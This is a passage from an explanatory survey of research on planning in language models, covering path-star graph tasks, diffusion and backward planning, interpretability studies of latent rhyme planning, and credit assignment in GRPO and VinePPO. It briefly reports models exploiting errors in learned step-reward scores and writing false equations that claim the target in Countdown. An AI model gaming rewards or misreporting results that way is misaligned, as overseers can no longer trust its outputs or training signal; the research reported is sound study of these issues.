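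This differs from the more familiar criticism that language models' small errors build up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error, but a program that checks the answer and backtracks might repair it. In the path-star task, the models failed at the first step, but when given the correct first node, the small transformer could finish even 40-node paths with high accuracy.

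Bachmann and Nagarajan then replaced the earlier path tokens with dummy tokens, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large now got between 97.8% and 99.9% of forward paths right on G(2, 5), G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(10, 5), but none on G(2, 20) or G(20, 5). On G(5, 5), it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, so it had apparently discovered the backward route without any reversed examples.

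### Adding the future to the training

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) added a backward task to training. One part of the network reads a sequence from its beginning up to some point, and another reads it from its end back to some later point. The network uses the outputs of both parts to predict the token after the first stretch and the token before the second. In the example, it might receive the graph and "7" from one side and "31" from the other, and have to predict the 25 that follows 7 and the 8 that precedes 31. At inference, it can write the path forward without the backward reader.

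This network solved G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(2, 20). When either the backward reader or the prediction of previous tokens was removed, it guessed. The network therefore fits the formula "backward in training, forward at inference", although the backward part predicts text and does not pass back a reward. On short stories, the original version trained about 15 times slower than a standard model, and a revised version about four times slower.

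Hu and colleagues also proved that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, the problem of determining whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Parity is a standard example of a problem that is hard to learn with gradient-based training.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training data without changing the network. In half of the training examples, they copied a piece of the later path to just after the start, between two special markers. The path 7, 25, 8, 31 might become 7, [8], 25, 8, 31. The model then has to write 8 before 25, which breaks the difficult step into two easier ones, from 31 back to 8 and from 8 back to 25.

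They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. After ordinary training, it guessed. After training on the modified data, it solved G(2, 5), G(5, 5) and G(20, 5) perfectly, even when it wrote the path without an inserted piece. On G(2, 10), it scored about 50% without an inserted piece and 91% when it first wrote a piece of the later path itself. A model with three times as many parameters solved G(2, 10) without writing anything extra. It also solved G(2, 5) and G(5, 5) after ordinary training, so the shortcut does not prevent every model from learning the task.

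In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer without backward prediction. It learned to predict both the next token and its own next hidden state, the list of numbers from which it predicts a token. The transformer solved close to 100% of G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7), while the Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on G(7, 7). Teoh and colleagues used Bachmann and Nagarajan's original set of 200,000 examples with 100 possible node numbers. They note that Hu and colleagues had an easier setting, with 50 node numbers and a constant supply of new graphs.

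Forward prediction can work here because each hidden state learns to predict the next, which learns to predict the one after that. Information about the end of the path can therefore pass back to the first step, much as value moves back along the corridor in TD learning. The method also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Teoh and colleagues' model solved 58.7% of these puzzles, compared with 33.1% for a model with ordinary training. Most of the models' arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote a false equation with the target as its answer.

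Noci, Bachmann and colleagues also work with hidden states in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). Before some tokens, their model runs several steps ahead internally, and training compares those steps with the tokens that actually follow. The model did substantially better than ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku.

Next-token training may have weaknesses besides the shortcut. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) introduced a binary-tree task in which the earlier nodes of the answer don't reveal the next one. On this task, next-token training began to produce planning, but training the model to predict several tokens at once still worked better.

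### Filling in the path from the goal

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, in whatever order is easiest, so it doesn't have to write from left to right. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, with nearly identical networks, on path-star graphs. When the diffusion model filled in one node at a time, it started at the goal and worked back to the centre.

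The autoregressive model could learn the task too. With up to 50 million examples, it exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the graphs if it also learned to predict the graph's description. But it needed far more examples than the diffusion model, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models trained on 200,000 examples, so their failure reflects how inefficiently models learn this task through next-token training. It does not show that such models can never learn it.

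Trainin and colleagues tested whether direction explained the gap by changing the task in three ways. They had both models write the path in reverse, had both predict only the first node after the centre, or gave both that node as a hint. In each version, the two models needed similar numbers of examples. The diffusion model's advantage therefore came from being able to predict the first node last.

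The diffusion model's accuracy also rose in a single jump during training, while the autoregressive model's rose in two, the first at the same point as the diffusion model's. Trainin and colleagues interpret this as the point when both models learned to move between neighbouring nodes. The diffusion model needed nothing more, but the autoregressive model still had to learn to combine these steps to look further ahead.

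The diffusion model did not always plan in the same order. In one variant of the task, there were junctions near both the start and the goal, and the model received a middle node that the path had to pass through. It started from this node and worked outward in both directions.

The method depends on filling in only a few nodes at each step. On G(2, 20), the model got 99.96% of nodes right when it filled in one at a time and 99.6% with two at a time, but only 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. Practical diffusion models write long texts one block at a time, which limits how far back they can work. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node path into two blocks, the model filled in the first block forward and the second mostly backward.

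Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model found a shortcut that made looking ahead unnecessary, instead of learning to do it. This is a fair description of what the model computed, but in planning research the shortcut is known as backward search, and unlike the Clever Hans cheat, it leads to the right answer.

In a comparison of full-size models, diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones on Countdown and Sudoku, but one diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, did much worse on a trip-planning test, largely because its answers did not follow the required format. The models differed in size and training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of planning direction.

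### Asking GPT-4o for the plan in reverse

All of those models were trained on the task. *Thinking Forward and Backward* instead tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, with only a few worked examples in the prompt. In the main test, the model had to find the shortest path between two nodes of a random graph. The researchers also counted how many steps breadth-first search, which explores all nearby nodes before more distant ones, needed when starting from each end.

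In each direction, GPT-4o generally did better when breadth-first search needed fewer steps that way. But at equal difficulty, it did worse when writing the plan from goal to start. The researchers suggest this is because the model writes from left to right and because its training text mostly runs forward.

They therefore tried "flipping" the problem. The model swaps the start and the goal, reverses any one-way connections, plans forward from the new start, and then converts the result into a plan for the original problem. The search still begins at the original goal, but the model writes each plan in its usual order.

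The table gives success rates over 200 problems per row. GPT-4o wrote up to six candidate plans for each problem and then chose one. In the last two columns, it used one of the two methods at random for each candidate.

| Problem | Forward | Reverse order | Flipped | Forward and reverse order | Forward and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way graph, 12 nodes | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
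| One-way graph, 12 nodes | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| One-way graph, 10 nodes, denser | 69.5% | 23.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 86.5% |
| Rearranging a list of numbers | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocksworld, four blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 48.5% |

Flipping removed most of the disadvantage of planning backward, but by itself it was no better than planning forward, since the difference between 62.5% and 67.0% is within the margin of error. The gain came from using both directions, partly because the candidate plans were more varied. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o tried to move a block before unstacking it in every forward plan it wrote, but not in the flipped version.

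Reversing the path made the task easy in the path-star experiments, but those models had trained on reversed paths, and each node had only one predecessor. The format of the prompt probably matters too. For one-way graphs, GPT-4o received lines such as "Node 0 points to nodes 1, 8, 10, 11", which make it easy to look up what follows a node. To find what comes before a node, it had to check every line. In two-way graphs, each connection appears under both of its nodes, and GPT-4o did only 8 percentage points worse in reverse order, compared with 33.5 in the one-way graph of the same size. It also did better on flipped one-way graphs when it first rewrote the list in the usual format, although it sometimes made errors in the rewriting.

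Planning in reverse order lowered success only slightly when the last step was easy to recognise. If the available operations could double or halve a list's length, a model could tell from a difference in length between start and goal that the plan needed one of them. In one such test, GPT-4o succeeded 53.5% of the time going forward and 52.0% in reverse order.

Flipping needs actions that can be undone and a complete goal state, as does training outward from a solved Rubik's Cube. Blocksworld goals can be partial, so GPT-4o first had to generate a complete arrangement to start from. The researchers say this is why flipping did worse than planning forward there.

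GPT-4o could sometimes tell which direction would be easier. When the researchers asked it which end of the graph had a bottleneck, it picked the direction with less search 78.5% of the time in two-way graphs and 60.5% in one-way graphs. With a single attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 87.5% of two-way graphs when it chose the direction, compared with 78.5% when it always flipped. In Blocksworld, it solved 27.0% of problems when it chose, compared with 33.0% when it always planned forward.

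### Working back from a diamond pickaxe

*BAR* (2025) applies backward planning to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. At the start of a game, a player can do many things unrelated to making a diamond pickaxe. Planning backward from the pickaxe leaves fewer options, because the recipe calls for three diamonds and two sticks, each with its own requirements.

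The BAR agent gives a language model one goal at a time. The model names the step that would achieve the goal and lists what that step requires. The agent puts the step on a stack and adds the requirements to a queue of goals. When the queue is empty, the agent reads the stack from the top, which puts the steps in forward order.

In STRIPS, every action comes with a complete list of preconditions, but here the language model must supply them and can leave some out. One plan had the agent mine stone right after making a wooden pickaxe, although the agent was above ground and had to dig down first. To catch such gaps, the language model rates each step of the finished plan from 1 to 10. If a step is rated below 5, the model plans forward from that step to the third step after it and adds anything missing. The agent can also store goal breakdowns that worked in the game and reuse them in later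 tasks.

The researchers compared the agent's plans with plans by Minecraft experts for 53 tasks. Two of the simpler methods they tested allow a more direct comparison of the two directions, because both ask a language model to reason through the plan, one forward and the other backward. The table gives the share of steps that matched the step at the same position in the experts' plan.

| Task group | GPT-4, forward | GPT-4, backward | Llama 3 8B, forward | Llama 3 8B, backward |
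|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 75.8% | 73.3% | 69.0% | 22.5% |
| Iron | 77.3% | 80.9% | 74.7% | 53.3% |
| Diamond | 68.5% | 86.5% | 55.2% | 29.5% |
| Redstone | 47.7% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 13.6% |
| Gold | 52.5% | 52.2% | 41.3% | 23.8% |

Backward reasoning helped GPT-4 a great deal on the diamond and redstone tasks, but made the much smaller Llama 3 8B worse on every task. Even when a problem is easier to solve from the goal, reasoning backward therefore helps only if the model can do it well enough.

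The full BAR agent scored highest in every group, and it beat the other methods with both Llama 3 and GPT-4. Backward reasoning alone made Llama 3 perform worse, so the direction of planning cannot explain that result. Handling one goal at a time and repairing the plan with forward steps probably account for much of the agent's advantage.

### Reasoning models on the same kinds of problem

Later models can solve much larger problems than the four-block ones on which GPT-4o scored 39.5%. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. GPT-5 matched LAMA, the forward planner from Suda's experiments, on standard planning problems. The models produced valid plans for Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and some plans reached 1,194 steps.

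Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) connected Blocksworld to the path-star task in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. The table corresponds to the centre node, and each tower of blocks to an arm. The model receives scrambled facts such as "b7 is on b4" and has to trace a chain of them to find out which tower holds a block and what lies on top of it.

In the main test, the model had to uncover target blocks in separate towers and stack them. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does stacking each target after the first. With two targets, one under three blocks and the other under one, the shortest plan takes 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 actions.

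Gemini 3 Pro, a Google reasoning model, found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA, which aims to find a plan quickly and not necessarily the shortest one, had difficulty at about 25. Bohnet and colleagues also restated the problems as abstract graphs, without words such as "unstack" that might prompt familiar solutions. Gemini still solved large problems, but began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently above 150.

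Gemini solved only about 58% of the main set. Bohnet and colleagues describe its successful plans as being as short as possible, but they also report that it solved only 21% of the problems optimally. When each tower held two targets, which makes the order of moves matter more, it solved only 10% optimally, and the plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

The written reasoning probably explains much of the improvement over earlier models. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that learning the first node requires a chain of thought, the reversed path, but their models had to name that node immediately and were never given the reversed path before the answer in training. A reasoning model can write the reversed path, 31, 8, 25, in its working and then begin its answer with 7, 25. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence in Gemini's reasoning that the model simulated the solution step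 by step, though they leave open whether it also relied on an internal map of the towers.

These tests compare language models with classical planners and don't compare forward with backward planning, so it is unclear whether asking a reasoning model for a plan in reverse order still hurts its performance. The requested order may matter less than it did for GPT-4o, because a reasoning model can work out the plan in one direction and write it in the other.

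## How language models prepare a rhyme before writing the line

A reasoning model can write out a plan before it answers. A model that starts a poem immediately can't do this, but it may still hold a plan in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at every token. Researchers call this latent or implicit planning. It matters for AI safety because someone who reads only the model's text would not see the plan.

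The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that it planned ahead rather than writing sensible words and looking for a rhyme only at the end. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that it did not plan.

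In the papers on this subject, "forward planning" means forming a goal early, such as the word "rabbit", and "backward planning" means letting that goal shape the words that come before it. Neither term has its usual meaning of a direction of search, and the model writes from left to right in both cases.

### Finding a "rabbit" feature and changing it

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any token. They worked out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. One might respond to the word "rabbit", another to the sound "it".

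The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which traces how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They traced back from the word "rabbit" to the newline token after "grab it". There, features for the sound "it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line.

The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers also had to test the real model. Each feature adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations. The researchers suppressed a feature by holding it at a negative multiple of its usual strength, and injected one that had not been active by adding its pattern. Suppose the activations at the newline were only two numbers, (3, 1), of which "rabbit" contributed (2, 0). Holding "rabbit" at −1 times its usual strength changes its contribution to (−2, 0), so the activations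 become (−1, 1). If the pattern for "green" is (0, 2), injecting it as well gives (−1, 3). The model then continues writing as usual and uses the changed numbers to compute later tokens.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they injected "green", the model wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They also suppressed both rhymes and injected "green" at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did this at the newline.

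The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", without the comparison. The researchers sampled 500 lines for each experiment of this kind.

The researchers next injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" version continued, "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines fit less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word. The 70% figure does not measure how often the rest of the line led up to the ending.

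Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have planned. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The study is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but weak evidence about how often it does.

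*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, with a different tool. One copy of the model translates activations into text, and another translates text back into activations. At the newline, the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", translated the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked only about half the time, and the tool sometimes describes things that are not in the prompt.

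### Steering 23 open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude, and transcoders are expensive to train. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used activation steering, which needs neither a transcoder nor any labelled features. They wrote first lines for ten families of rhymes with the help of a language model and recorded the activations at one token near the end of each line. To turn a "sick" rhyme into a "pain" rhyme, they calculated

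steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They added this vector at the same token of a new "sick" line, either the line's last word or the newline after it, then counted how often the next line ended in a "pain" rhyme. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and token that worked best.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. In most of them, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the model's normal rhyme did without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

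Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to find out whether the middle of a line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. If it completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words make that rhyme more likely. Every model produced the line's rhyme more often than chance. The effect was about as strong for lines written under steering, with their new rhyme, as for ordinary lines. The researchers conclude that all these models, from 1 billion parameters up, plan implicitly.

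Steering the last word of a line can change the next line's rhyme, but this is weak evidence that the model plans ahead. The activations at that word have to represent how it sounds, and a model with no plan could still use that information when it reaches the end of the next line. The regeneration test is better evidence because it measures the words in between, but it may also pick up shared subject matter. A first line about the night leads naturally to a second line about the night, which makes "light" easy to guess.

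Testing models with questions avoids some of this difficulty. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and in all of them the article changed before the model wrote the noun.

### A stricter definition

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require more before they call something planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that

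- causes the model to produce it, later than the very next token
- causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025), an earlier version of the work, used the same definition. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". That could meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whichever city was the capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model needs to know the noun to choose "an".

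Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing features for words such as "accountant" made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made it more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which often got the article wrong without intervention. These two models seemed to have an early form of the same mechanism.

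In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to match. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition.

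For the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen took two lines a model had written, one with steering and one without, and removed the last word from each. The steered model then completed both lines. It produced the new rhyme equally often, so steering had not led the model to write earlier words that set up that rhyme any better than the original ones. Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", by representing "night" a few words early, but planning a whole line was rare.

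The same model can plan in one task and improvise in another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that represented a later word and, when suppressed, changed both that word and the ones before it, but found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word.

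In some programming tasks, however, they did find such features. One program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model represented this "1" several tokens before writing it, while it was choosing a comma. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

### Present at the newline, but rarely used there

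A representation can also be present without affecting what the model writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first trained linear probes, like those used on the Sokoban network, to predict the rhyme word from activations at the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did much better. The advantage of probing at the newline rather than at the next token generally grew with model size in all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3).

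They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked which of the two words the next line rhymed with. A successful patch produced the line "and hoped that someone would appear."

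Of 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the newline to prepare the rhyme. In its early layers, changing the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, changing that word stopped having this effect and changing the newline began to have it, with a peak success rate of 63%. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so its 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. When the researchers changed the newline at every layer at once, the rhyme switched in 67% of lines from Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% of lines from any other model.

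Most of the effect was traced to five attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the other models, attention may simply copy the rhyme to the newline, while later tokens get it from the original word.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the newline in smaller models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a word there while Gemma 2 2B composed the next line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but its rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

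The features Jacopin injected may represent "say this word now" rather than a plan for later, so the test could have missed a plan. Jacopin therefore replaced all the activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from a matching poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a switch rate as low as 1.4%.

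These results led to a correction. Jacopin (2026) had reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Anthropic's finding replicated in two small open models. According to a note added in July 2026, the token that mattered in those models was the last one before the rhyme, and the newline had no effect.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Effect on the rhyme | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
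|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing the newline worked in 70% of cases | Yes, in the published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Changing the last word worked in all | Yes, by the regeneration test |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Changing the end of the first line worked up to about 40% of the time | Little sign of it in couplets |
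| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Changing the newline clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Changing the newline had no clear effect | No |

Much of the conflict is about what counts as a plan. If any early representation that controls the rhyme counts, all of Maar and colleagues' models plan. But if the model must also choose earlier words to suit the rhyme, the Qwen-3 models seldom plan a couplet. Ma and Rui ask a separate question, which is where the controlling representation is. A model could control the rhyme from the newline and still write a line whose earlier words don't prepare for its ending.

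The studies mostly agree on location. Maar and colleagues could also steer some models at the newline, but the effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same for Gemma 3 27B and did not test Gemma 2. Jacopin's smaller models fit the pattern too. Jacopin suggests that models may use the newline only above a certain size, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Gemma also gives the newline its own token, while Qwen and Llama combine it with the preceding comma. This difference in tokenization cannot be the whole explanation either, because the smaller Gemma 3 models have the same separate token and don't use it for the rhyme.

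The disagreement over earlier words is harder to resolve, because Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3 models. Their methods differ, however. The regeneration test removes the first line and the steering, then checks whether the remaining words favour the rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen keep both in place and check whether the new words favour the rhyme more than the old ones did. If the first line and the steering already push the model toward the rhyme, the words in between may add little.

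Hanna and Ameisen's results without steering are compatible with this explanation. Models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after their original lines, but only about 60% of the time after lines written under steering. The words written under steering may therefore have favoured the original rhyme less. However, the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which inflates the first figure. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

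### Backward search, or writing forward to a goal?

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as reasoning backwards from "rabbit" to the words before it. A backward search, as planners such as HSPr do it, would start with "rabbit", find words that could come just before it, such as "a starving", then words that could come before those, such as "was like", and continue to the beginning of the line.

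A goal-conditioned forward generator would do something simpler. It would write from the beginning and choose each word to suit both the line so far and the goal. Probability theory gives the rule for doing this exactly:

P(next word | line so far, goal) ∝ P(next word | line so far) × P(goal | line so far, next word)

Suppose that after "His hunger was", the model would normally write "like" 10% of the time and "a" 40% of the time. Suppose also that the line would end in "rabbit" 20% of the time after "like" and 1% of the time after "a". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 2% for "like" and 0.4% for "a", so with "rabbit" as the goal, "like" becomes five times as likely as "a".

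The last factor in the rule serves the same purpose as the backward messages in the corridor. A network could learn to estimate this factor from examples, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned to estimate the results of searches. It could then write towards "rabbit" without taking any backward steps at inference.

Three kinds of evidence would help show whether the model searches backward from the rhyme. First, intermediate steps should appear before the model writes the line, beginning with those nearest the end. Researchers saw something like this in the Sokoban network, where routes grew back from the targets. In a poem, "rabbit" should become readable at the newline first, then a phrase such as "a starving", then the comparison. Second, removing one of those steps while leaving "rabbit" in place should disrupt the earlier words in the line. Third, longer lines should need more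 computation, as longer corridors did in Sokoban.

None of the poem studies reports such a chain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible endings and their sounds at the newline, and "rabbit" influenced the word "like" through features that are normally active just before a comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that fetch the rhyme from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four examples, copying only those heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. The heads mattered at only a few tokens, usually late in the line.

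Forward generation toward a goal explains these findings more simply than backward search. But the transcoder captures only part of Claude's computation, so the researchers could have missed a short backward chain.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which let models avoid looking ahead in the path-star task, may also give them little reason to plan in either way. During training, the text supplies the "an" before "accountant" even if the model fails to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may give it more reason to plan, because a poor early word then affects everything the model writes after it.

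## Reasoning models and provers trained on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model trains on answers it has written. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and it writes a whole solution, from the first token to the last. The program scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then passes that score back to the tokens and changes their probabilities. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, learned to write long chains of reasoning this way.

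### One score for every token

The usual rule for passing the score back is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets an "advantage" that compares its reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and all the tokens of the other six less likely.

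The Sokoban network learned by a similar rule, but it had to estimate the expected reward itself. PPO, an older method for training language models, gets that estimate from a second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives larger advantages on problems where nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single correct attempt out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

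GRPO's score is an undiscounted Monte Carlo return, like the game results used to train AlphaGo Zero, so it doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the result. If a solution has nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, all ten steps get −0.58. A wrong step gets +1.73 if the solution later recovers and reaches the right answer. These scoring errors partly average out over many attempts.

Credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the result, matters more as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, puts an easy maths solution at about 500 tokens and a hard competition solution at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Tool-using agents routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. One wrong tool call in the third turn can then cause dozens of later, correct actions to receive the same penalty.

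### Scoring each step

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the value of each step directly. Their program stops a solution after a step, has the model finish it nine times, and takes the share of correct endings as the value. If two of nine continuations succeed starting before a step and eight of nine succeed starting after it, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 2/9, or about 0.67. This is the TD error without discounting, using measured values instead of learned ones. In their data, most steps barely changed the chance of success.

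The method has to restart from the middle of an attempt, which is easy with text because the program can feed the partial solution back into the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on two models and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). It reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times faster, although each round of training took up to five times longer. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

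A process reward model avoids the repeated sampling by learning to score steps. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) trained one to predict how much each step changes the chance of a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with this model was about six times more sample-efficient and 7% more accurate than with a learned model that scored only whole solutions.

These learned scores can be wrong, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit their errors. Adding scores along a solution can make this worse. In *DeepSeekMath*'s step-by-step version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. If three steps score 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, their tokens get −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, so training makes the first step less likely, despite its positive score, because of the third. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such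 sums amplify the reward model's mistakes and let the trained model exploit steps with falsely high scores.

### What finer credit costs

Most of these comparisons count training steps or attempts but not the work each one takes. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted every generated token and every hour of training in 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. For their version of step credit, they cut each solution at five points and sampled up to four continuations from each point.

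With four continuations, the method led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so with the same number of tokens it made only 50 updates to GRPO's 584. The table shows how far it trailed GRPO on MATH problems, over twelve pairs of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Continuations at each cut | Same number of tokens | Same training time |
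|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

In a further test with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues gave four versions of step credit the same training time as GRPO. None beat GRPO. The two closest, one modelled on VinePPO and one that used a single continuation per cut, were both 1.1 points behind.

This doesn't refute Kazemnejad and colleagues' result. They compared VinePPO's time with that of PPO, which also has to train a value network, and they started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Their comparison with GRPO gave both methods the same number of attempts but did not count VinePPO's extra continuations. The newer study does show that, at least for small models and short solutions, better results per update are poor evidence that step credit is worth the extra computation.

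Singh and colleagues got a more reliable gain by choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time, much as Florensa and colleagues kept starting points of medium difficulty for their robot arm. This added 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another on the same token budget, but brought no significant gain for the other four on the main set of problems. Retuning GRPO's learning rate gained nearly as much.

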